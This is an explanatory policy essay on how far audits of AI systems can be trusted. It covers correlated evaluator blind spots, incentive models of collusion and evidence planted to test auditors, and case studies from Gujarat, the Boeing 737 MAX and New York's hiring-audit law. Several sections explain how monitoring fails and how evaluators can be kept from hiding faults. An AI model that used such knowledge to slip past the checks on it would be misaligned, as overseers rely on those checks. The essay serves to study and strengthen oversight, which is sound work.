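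People also struggle to combine testimony. Schum and Martin asked 20 people to weigh evidence from witnesses. When the subjects judged each testimony as a whole, they gave a second witness who repeated the first almost the same weight as the first. This double-counting is most serious when the first witness is highly credible, because the second then adds hardly anything. The subjects stopped double-counting when they estimated the probability of each step separately and the researchers combined the estimates. A minister with two favourable reports could easily make the same mistake.

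### Adding a second evaluator

Suppose a second evaluator, just as good as the first, examines the system itself. If the two make their errors independently, both will pass only 4 of the 100 unsafe systems and 729 of the 900 safe ones. A system that passes both evaluations then has about a 0.5% chance of being unsafe.

Evaluators who use similar tests will often miss the same things, however. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula for the chance that two checks both miss a fault:

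P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

Here pA and pB are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if two evaluators with equal miss rates always miss the same systems. The product pA·pB is the chance of a joint miss under independence, and the rest is the extra chance due to correlation. If both miss rates are 20% and the correlation is 0.5, 12% of unsafe systems get past both evaluators, instead of 4% under independence. If their false alarms are correlated to the same degree, the risk after two passes is about 1.5%.

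The second evaluator still catches 80% of unsafe systems overall, but it catches only 8 of the 20 that the first one misses, or 40%. The same applies if the first check is the developer's own testing. An outside evaluator's overall catch rate can be high even if it finds few of the problems that the developer overlooked, which are the ones the overseer needs it to find.

More evaluators help less and less. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a measure from survey sampling, the effective number of opinions:

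n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of evaluators is the number of independent evaluators whose average verdict would be as steady as that of n correlated ones. At a correlation of 0.5, two evaluators are worth 1.33 independent ones, and ten are worth 1.82. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at 0.5 no panel is worth more than two independent evaluators. This measure describes how much the average verdict varies. To work out how often the whole panel misses the same fault, an overseer has to know why the evaluators' errors coincide.

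### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the majority output is used. The method's promised reliability depends on different teams making different mistakes, and software engineers once hoped that having the teams work apart would make their errors independent. The method was expensive, but people have started experimenting with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

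Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

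Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If they had failed independently, we would expect about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed.

The students' training did not explain the overlap, since every common fault Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both universities. They did not blame the specification either, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. Some programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. Programs that shared a misconception did not always fail together. Four programs wrongly treated comparing the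 cosines of angles as equivalent to comparing the angles, but that fault made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that extra versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that they are useless. The same lesson seems right for AI evaluation, because two teams that are kept apart can still find the same thing difficult, even though they can't copy each other.

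Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained mathematically how this could happen. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. The average of θ is the failure rate of a program picked at random. Two programs picked independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

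The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though nobody copied anyone else's work. For AI evaluators, the inputs would be unsafe systems. Suppose that one unsafe system in nine has a flaw that no evaluator can find, and that each evaluator independently misses the flaws in 10% of the others. Each evaluator then misses 20% of the unsafe systems, and any two both miss 12%. These are the same figures as for the evaluators with a correlation of 0.5.

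### The limit on what a panel can catch

Reliability engineers have a simple way to describe such shared blind spots, the beta-factor model of common-cause failure. Let γ be the chance that a fault is one that everybody misses for the same reason. If it isn't, each reviewer misses it independently with probability q. Then:

P(one reviewer misses) = p = γ + (1 − γ)q

P(all k reviewers miss) = γ + (1 − γ)q^k

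The beta factor is γ/p, the share of an evaluator's misses that come from the common cause. In the running example, γ is 1/9, q is 0.1 and the beta factor is 0.56. Two evaluators together miss 12% of unsafe systems, three miss 11.2%, and adding more cannot reduce the rate below 11.1%. But a second evaluator whose errors were independent of the first's would reduce the joint miss rate to 4%. Ghanem and Al-Bander make this point about AI auditors that share components with the system they audit. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives expected beta factors of about 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems of diverse design. At 0.05, the limit in the example would be 1%.

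The correlation between pairs of evaluators is not enough to show that such a limit exists. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the same pairwise figures also fit a case where faults range smoothly from easy to hard to find and none is impossible to find. In the running example, 3.7% of unsafe systems would then get past all nine evaluators, instead of 11.1%, and a larger panel would miss fewer still. An overseer would need results from panels of at least three evaluators to tell the two cases apart.

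### Safety arguments with two legs

An overseer can also ask for a different kind of evidence, instead of a second opinion on the same kind. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, in which several independent claims all had to be true. Confidence in such arguments falls quickly as claims are added, so a conclusion that needs ten independent claims, each 95% certain, is only about 60% certain. The paper suggests that several diverse arguments for the same claim might give more confidence in it.

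Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out how much a second argument, or "leg", can add to confidence in a safety claim. They imagined a software safety system that is claimed to fail less than once in every thousand times it is needed. One leg was 4,602 tests without a failure, and the other was a successful verification that the program meets its specification. The tests could miss failures if the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each output was right, is faulty, and the verification is worth little if the specification is wrong.

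In one case, each leg alone left a 12% chance that the claim was false, and the two together left 4.5%. That is a large improvement, but naively multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%. In another case, testing alone left a 7.4% chance, verification alone left 12%, and the two together left 6.2%, so verification added little to the tests.

The cases differ in several ways, but an important one is how often the oracle and the specification are wrong together. In the less successful case, the probability that both were wrong was 10%, compared with 4% if they had been independent. In the successful case, it was also 10%, compared with 17.5% under independence. (The paper's text calls the association in the successful case positive, but the probabilities it lists, which do give the 4.5%, make it negative.) The large gain therefore came from two legs that were less likely to fail together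 than independent legs would have been.

Sometimes a second leg contributed almost nothing. In one example, verification alone gave 67.018% confidence in the claim, and adding 19,921 successful tests raised it to 67.025%. In another, adding successful verification to successful tests lowered confidence. The tests alone raised it from 80% to 99.96%, and verification alone raised it to 96.6%, but with both it was only 96.7%.

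This can happen because a program may pass verification when the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright assumed, to be cautious, that it always would, so a pass could mean either that the program was good or that the specification was wrong. In the example, the two passes together raised the chance of a wrong specification from 0.03% to 3.7%, and a wrong specification made a bad program more likely. They doubted that real experts would hold all the beliefs this example needs, and left open how often the problem arises in practice.

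The running example shows a simpler version of the effect. The table gives the chance that a system is unsafe after every evaluator on a panel has passed it. Each evaluator has the same error rates as before. In the last two columns, the correlation between any two evaluators is 0.5 for both false alarms and misses.

| Evaluators, all passing the system | Independent errors | Shared blind spot | Faults of varying difficulty |
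|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 9 | under 0.001% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 3.5% | 0.3% |

If evaluators may share a blind spot, twenty unanimous passes are less reassuring than one. Evaluators sometimes flag safe systems by mistake, so at least one of the twenty would probably have flagged even a safe system. Complete agreement starts to suggest that they all have the same blind spot. If some faults are just harder to detect than others, each further pass still adds reassurance, but far less than if the evaluators' errors were independent.

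For an AI system, the two legs might be tests before release and monitoring afterwards. In the invented chain from the developer to the minister, the search tool serves as the oracle because it decides which transcripts contain violations. If the regulator monitored the released model with the same tool, the two legs would look quite different, but both would fail if the tool failed. Using another tool, or having people read a random sample of the logs, would probably add more assurance than doing much more monitoring with the same tool.

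### Numbers that nobody has measured for AI audits

Nobody has measured the main quantities in these formulas for real audits of AI systems. These quantities include the share of systems that are unsafe, evaluators' miss and false-alarm rates, the share of alarms that go-betweens suppress, and the correlation between different evaluators' errors. The beta factor and the size of any shared blind spot are also unknown.

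Ghanem and Al-Bander had to assume most of these values. They assumed that 90% of the misses of an AI auditor from the same model family as the audited system have a common cause, and that an internal team reports 60% of the faults that reach it. Under those assumptions, a conventional internal audit with a second AI agent reveals 5.9% of the missed faults that it could in principle detect. When they varied the two assumptions within ranges they thought reasonable, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. They derived one beta factor from data on AI models judging text, but they call its transfer to audits a hypothesis.

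Researchers could measure some of these quantities by planting known faults, as Ghanem and Al-Bander propose. If they planted 50 faults and two evaluators each missed 20% of them, both would miss about two of the same faults if their errors were independent, and about six if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Finding out whether all evaluators share a blind spot would take several hundred planted faults. At the same miss rate and correlation, three evaluators would all miss 11.2% of the faults if they shared a blind spot and 8.8% if the faults merely varied in difficulty.

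The overseer can also detect suppression by counting how many planted faults it eventually hears about. If the evaluator catches 80% and the minister hears of only 40%, go-betweens have suppressed half the alarms. The method assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, as did the invented developer's trial of its search tool. The overseer also cannot use it to estimate how many of the systems that developers submit are unsafe. If the share were 20% instead of 10%, the risk after hearing directly of one pass would be 5.3% instead of 2.4%, even with an equally good evaluator.

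## What keeps an intermediary honest?

The calculations about go-betweens assumed that they suppress a fixed share of alarms. In practice, that share depends on what a go-between gains by keeping quiet and what it risks. Economists have worked out when a go-between does better by being honest than by keeping quiet, and in one case researchers tested the remedies on real auditors.

### Bargains between supervisor and supervised

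Tirole (1985, usually cited in the 1986 journal version), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed organisations with three levels. A principal hires an agent to do some work, and a supervisor to find out how well the agent does it. In an oversight chain, these are the overseer, the auditee and the intermediary. In one of Tirole's examples, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer checks a sample and reports the number of faults to the owner, who cannot judge quality before paying.

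If the engineer and the worker cannot make side deals, a fixed salary is enough to keep the engineer honest, because he earns the same whatever he reports. The owner can then dock the worker's pay for any faults the engineer reports. But docking pay makes a clean report valuable to the worker, who can secretly offer the engineer a share of that value. Tirole showed that if the two can agree terms before the work starts, and the owner observes nothing but delivery, the engineer's reports are worthless at any salary. The pair will choose whichever report brings them the most money in total and split the money, so the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

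The overseer is better off if the evaluator and the developer can bargain only after the evaluator has found something. Suppose the evaluator finds a serious fault in a model and has evidence that it could hide but could not have faked. Let D be what the developer would lose if the evaluator reported the fault, and let k be the benefit to the evaluator of each dollar the developer spends on buying its silence. This benefit is usually less than a dollar because disguised payments are wasteful. For example, a consulting contract takes work to carry out. The evaluator can therefore gain at most b = kD by staying silent.

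Let w be the overseer's reward for reporting a fault, p the chance that someone discovers a concealed one, and L what the evaluator loses if that happens. An evaluator who reports gets w, and one who stays silent gets up to b − pL. The evaluator therefore has reason to report only if:

w + pL ≥ b

Suppose a report would delay a release and cost the developer $20 million, and k is a quarter. Silence can then be worth $5 million to the evaluator. If discovery would cost the evaluator $10 million in lost business but has a 10% chance, the expected penalty is $1 million. The overseer would have to offer a $4 million reward to make up the difference. At a 50% chance of discovery, no reward would be necessary. But if the evaluator were a small organisation with only $3 million to lose, even certain discovery would not offset the $5 million.

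An evaluator who earned $4 million for each fault reported would be tempted to exaggerate minor faults or to threaten the developer with a bad report. Overseers therefore have good reason to make concealment riskier or silence less valuable, rather than offer large rewards.

Tirole expected most hidden rewards to be something other than money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French state organisations usually sided with their workers and were poor sources of information about their own shops. In AI, the hidden reward may be access to future models. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators need good relations with developers to get this access, and so may feel pressure to avoid damaging findings. The developer does not have to offer or threaten anything to create this pressure.

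Long relationships make collusion between an evaluator and a developer easier, because each side can return a favour later. Tirole thought this helped explain why organisations use outside consultants and why governments rotate civil servants between posts. But rotation also loses useful experience, because an evaluator who has worked with a developer for years knows better where to look.

The developer can also punish the evaluator for speaking up. *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2013) shows that an overseer who intervenes only after receiving a report can make this problem worse, because the intervention reveals that somebody talked. The paper concludes that the overseer must blur the connection between reports and interventions. A regulator could do so by also inspecting some developers it has received no reports about.

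### Paying someone to look

An evaluator can fail by never inspecting the evidence, which leaves it with no findings to conceal. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to deals in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. A supervisor may also neglect the work without a bribe because it takes effort. Such neglect alone could explain why QinetiQ approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports.

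*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) illustrates the problem with a restaurant owner, Ann, who employs Bob to check each night that the cash in the till matches the bills. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob cannot know which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

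The same reasoning gives the size of the payments. Suppose a regulator plants a violation in 5% of the files it sends to an evaluator, and examining a file properly costs the evaluator $1,000. An evaluator who calls every file clean without opening it saves $1,000 per file but misses the planted violations. Examining files is worthwhile only if the payment for finding a planted violation is at least $1,000 divided by 0.05, or $20,000. The payment for correctly calling a file clean must be at least $1,000 divided by 0.95, or about $1,053, or the evaluator could do better by calling every file a violation without opening it. If the regulator plants violations in only 1% of files, the minimum payment for finding one rises to $100,000. Making the evaluator forfeit a deposit for each planted violation it misses would have the same effect.

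Governments and companies already use versions of this scheme. Rahman's examples include American airport security, where officials project images of bombs onto inspectors' screens, and police departments that leave wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they hand them in. Companies hire mystery shoppers, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, has mixed images of known quality into those it asks people to judge.

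In its simplest form, the scheme punishes Bob for reporting a real theft by someone else on a night when Ann took nothing. This doesn't matter in Rahman's model, where everyone's incentives are right and nobody else steals. A regulator could not assume that, so it would have to investigate any alarm about a file it had not tampered with before deciding whether to pay for the report.

Rahman also acknowledged that the scheme fails if the people involved collude. If someone tells Bob which nights Ann took money, he can collect his wage without counting. In an AI audit, the developer should therefore not know which violations are planted. But transcripts come from the developer's systems, so a regulator would need some way to insert violations without the developer's staff noticing.

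### Reputation and shopping for a verdict

Many auditors have no such tests to pass, and their reputation is supposed to keep them honest. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, sets out the usual argument from finance, which is that an auditor with many clients would lose more business by covering up for one of them than that client could pay. The argument fails if the market cannot tell when an auditor has got something wrong, or if one client accounts for a large share of the auditor's income. It can also fail if the auditor is about to leave the business and no longer needs a good reputation.

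Legal liability could add to the expected penalty. Some scholars want gatekeepers such as auditors and rating agencies to be liable even when they were not careless (strict liability), while others would hold them liable only for negligence. Langenbucher argues against extending a version of strict liability from finance to those who check AI. She prefers accreditation, independence requirements and a body inside the client similar to an audit committee.

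*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models how reputation can fail to keep credit rating agencies honest. These agencies assess how likely borrowers are to default. The company issuing an investment pays the agency only if the company chooses to publish the rating. In the model, an agency with bad news about an investment will still rate it "good" if the fee is larger than what the agency expects to lose from damage to its reputation. Investors discover the lie only if the investment defaults.

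For example, suppose that half of all investments are bad, that the agency's information is right 90% of the time, and that a bad investment defaults 20% of the time. An agency that gives a good rating when its information points to a bad investment then has an 18% chance of being caught. If the fee is $1 million, the agency's reputation must be worth at least $5.6 million to keep it honest. In a boom, defaults are rarer and more investors trust ratings without question, so inflating ratings becomes more attractive.

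Developers who shop around for a favorable evaluator can mislead people even if every evaluator is honest. In the running example, 10% of systems are unsafe, and an evaluator catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Suppose every developer whose system fails quietly hires a second evaluator, equally good and with independent errors, and publishes only the pass. Out of 1,000 systems, 36 unsafe ones and 891 safe ones get a pass, so 3.9% of the systems with a published pass are unsafe, compared with 2.4% when each developer uses a single evaluator.

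Bolton and his co-authors found that two competing rating agencies can serve investors worse than a monopoly, although two ratings could in principle give them more information. They cite research that found the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as Fitch, a third large agency, gained market share.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2008), in *Rating-Shopping*, argued that published ratings are biased upwards when assets are complex enough for honest agencies to disagree and issuers can choose among the ratings. Errors alone do not produce this bias. AI evaluation seems vulnerable to the same bias, because two competent teams can get quite different results from the same model depending on how they prompt it and which tools they give it.

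Bolton and colleagues propose a three-part remedy. Issuers must pay before they see the rating, so that the agency doesn't lose its fee by giving a low one. They must also disclose every rating they obtain, or they could pay for several and publish only the best. But an agency that has already been paid has less reason to work hard, so someone may also need to oversee its methods.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

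Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants and report to the state regulator. The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification over inaccurate reports. Yet according to both auditors and plants, a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), less than the cost of taking the readings.

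Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, of which 233 were in the treatment group and 240 stayed under the old rules. The researchers chose the groups at random and changed four things for the treatment plants:

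- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Control plants reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The median "back-check" took place ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

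Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of control plants. The control plants' auditors had reported 7% of readings for airborne particulates as above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors put 73% of particulate readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the control auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

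The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked for both groups of plants reported more pollution at the treatment plants, so the improvement did not come just from using better auditors. But misreporting did not stop. At treatment plants, 39% of auditors' particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

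The treatment plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary) lower than that of the control plants. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, seem to have made most of the cuts. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The difference in averages also depends partly on a few control plants with extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

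The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every treatment plant got all four and the sample was too small to test them separately. The accuracy bonuses may have helped. Reported pollution at treatment plants had been falling and jumped when the bonuses began, but the researchers had not randomised the timing.

Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable despite the back-checks. Without back-checks, a plant could still bribe even a well-paid auditor. In terms of the condition for honesty, random assignment and central payment made silence less valuable, back-checks made discovery more likely, and the bonuses rewarded accurate reporting.

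### AI audits without a true reading

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because two people who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should usually get similar numbers. No instrument gives a true reading of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A second team may get a different answer because it prompted the model differently, or the same answer because it shares the original team's blind spot. Bonuses for agreeing with a back-check would reward evaluators for using the same method as everyone else, even if that method was bad.

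Some parts of an evaluator's work have right answers that another team can check. The team can rerun the reported tests on a stored copy of the model, recount the violations in the same transcripts, and use the access logs to see how many transcripts the evaluator opened. These checks would expose an evaluator that had invented its results, as many of Gujarat's auditors apparently had, but they would not show how many violations the search tool had missed.

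Random assignment would also be harder. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked on the Gujarat plants. Brundage and his co-authors estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI, mostly in a handful of specialised organisations. Apollo Research, for example, focuses on deception by AI models, and SecureBio on biological risks. Choosing at random from all of these organisations would often pick the wrong specialist, and there might be only two or three to choose from within a speciality.

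The fall in pollution also depended on the regulator's willingness to act. In the year before the study, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. More truthful audits may not change what developers do if nobody penalises them for bad findings.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

American aircraft certification is a test of whether an intermediary can be independent while working for the company it checks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of its checking to manufacturers' employees, who know the aircraft best and whose work it lacked the resources to duplicate. Under an earlier arrangement, the FAA individually appointed the engineers who acted on its behalf, and they reported to it directly. Since 2009, Boeing has used a system in which the company selects and manages these engineers.

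Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A US House committee that investigated the certification reported in 2020 that some of Boeing's delegated engineers had known about a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that they had not told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the delegated staff who responded reported undue pressure.

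These engineers had much to lose by speaking up, since Boeing controlled their salaries and careers. Concealment was also hard to discover, because the FAA relied on the same people to tell it what to look at. The condition for honesty could therefore fail even if nobody had bribed them.

Defenders of delegation can point out that American air travel became extremely safe while the FAA was delegating. Employing reviewers outside the manufacturer does not guarantee their independence, since the committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. The case is therefore better evidence against letting the manufacturer control the delegates than against using its staff at all. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve delegates individually and introduced penalties for manufacturers' managers who interfere with them. Similar protections would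 make sense for a developer's own safety staff if a regulator relied on their findings.

### Who should pay for AI audits?

Philanthropy and payments from developers fund most AI assessment organisations, according to Brundage and colleagues. They discuss several alternatives but recommend none, because there is little evidence about how well they work.

The simplest model is for the auditee to pay. Those who create the risk then bear the cost, and funding grows with the demand for audits. The objection is that auditors compete to please the people they audit, as they did in Gujarat. Defenders of the model can reply that the worst problems come from particular terms, which a regulator can change by requiring advance payment and disclosure of every audit. Brundage and his co-authors also suggest standard contracts and waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors. But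 a developer who can choose next year's auditor still has some influence over this year's report.

With a pooled levy, every developer pays into a fund and somebody else hires the auditors. Auditors who get paid regardless of the quality of their work may become lazy, but back-checks and bonuses for accuracy, which Gujarat used alongside its central fund, may help prevent this. An industry body in charge of the fund may also prefer undemanding auditors, which is a reason to have someone outside the industry run it.

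Insurers have a financial interest in accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But their interest ends at the limit of the policy. An insurer that covers $500 million of damage would bear only 1% of a $50 billion disaster, and it would have little reason to pay for audits aimed at the other 99%. It might also keep its findings to itself. Governments could require insurers to raise their limits and publish their findings, though insurers might then refuse to offer cover. Insurance therefore seems better suited to paying for audits of common, moderate harms than of catastrophes.

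The state can pay for work on risks that no insurer would cover. But a government may want its country's leading AI company to succeed, and the minister who wants a model released may also control the evaluators' budget. Fixed funding over several years and a legal right to publish would weaken that influence. Brundage and his co-authors report that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, which is evidence against the common concern that governments can't hire enough experts.

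Charitable donors gain nothing directly from a favourable verdict, and they can fund research on new methods before anyone is willing to buy it. But they may hold strong views about AI or own shares in AI companies, and an evaluator with one main donor may be reluctant to contradict that donor. Having several donors and publishing the grants would help. Philanthropy is harder to rely on permanently because donors can lose interest.

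None of these funding models removes the evaluator's need for access to the developer's models. Suppose that, of the $5 million that silence was worth in the earlier example, $1 million came from future fees and $4 million from continued access. A levy, an insurer, the state or a donor could replace the fees, but silence would still be worth $4 million unless the developer had no power to withdraw access. An evaluator that stood to lose $10 million if discovered would then have a financial reason to report the fault only if the chance of discovery were above 40%.

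## What have mandatory algorithm audits delivered?

Two laws require companies to hire auditors for their algorithms and publish the auditors' conclusions. New York City's Local Law 144 has covered automated hiring tools since July 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms, which published their first audit reports in late 2024. Under both laws, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there. Most of the overseers, such as job applicants, platform users and city officials, could not do the auditor's work themselves.

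### What a New York bias audit measures

Local Law 144 applies to software that replaces or substantially assists an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

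The auditor compares how people of different sexes and races fare. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that screens 100 men and 100 women and advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, for selection rates of 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each rate by the highest one gives an "impact ratio" of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, although the employer may lose a discrimination case under another law.

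For tools that score candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, but the employer may use the score very differently. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, of whom 16 are men. The published impact ratio for women would be 1, even though the ratio for interviews would be 0.25.

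### Finding the audits

The city has no public register of these audits, so researchers had to search employers' websites. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. Under the city's rules, it generally doesn't if some other criterion counts at least as much as the tool's output and the output doesn't override human judgement. An employer without an audit report may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which is true.

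The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Most hiring tools may treat groups fairly evenly, or employers with worse results may have concluded that the law did not apply to them.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report, and such software often has automated features. Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, so most individual ratios could still be 0.8 or higher.

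### Who supplies the data

The auditor normally works from records of how the tool treated real applicants, supplied by employers or the company that sells the tool. Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors for a 2024 study. According to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues, the auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that loose wording in the law would let bad actors pick favourable data.

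The law lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose ten employers each screen 100 men and 100 women. Nine of them advance 50 of each, and the tenth advances 50 men and 25 women. The tenth employer's impact ratio is 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 0.95, and all ten employers can publish it. Readers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit on its website. Gerchick and colleagues also found that several employers' audits of tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to repeat results from the same analysis. An applicant who compared them might think the audits had confirmed each other.

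Where real records are too few, the auditor may use "test data" instead, as happened in about 16% of the reports. In some of these, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and in others every group had exactly the same selection rate. Such results may have no connection with how the tool treats real applicants.

Records are also incomplete, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. The auditor leaves these people out of the ratios and only has to report how many there were. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' details were missing, and in several audits more applicants lacked them than had them. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has a known applicants of whom s advanced, and x applicants are of unknown group, then the group's true selection rate must lie within these limits:

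s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower limit applies if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and none advanced, and the upper limit if all of them belonged to it and advanced. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, if 20 more applicants had not stated their sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120. If the men's rate stayed at 0.5, the women's impact ratio would be between 0.67 and 1, instead of the published 0.8.

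In the audits that gave the necessary figures, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. Assuming that they resembled the other applicants reduced the share to 28%. An overseer who read only the published ratios would not see either figure.

### How the city checked

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's reviewers looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies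 had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, performs such audits.)

The 17 are potential violations, and a full investigation might have cleared some of them. But the department had not followed its own procedure for these reviews or asked the city's technology office for help. It also chose the 32 companies from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of companies with published audits, so its review could not have caught any company that had published nothing.

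The department relied on complaints to catch those, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most complaints don't reach the department.

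The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified.

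The city has since changed its general approach to enforcement. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, took over the department in early 2026, and the mayor gave it more money and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Cases under Local Law 144 are now more likely, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025. Illinois has acted more directly. Its human rights law has, since January 2026, prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

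### Audits of Europe's largest platforms

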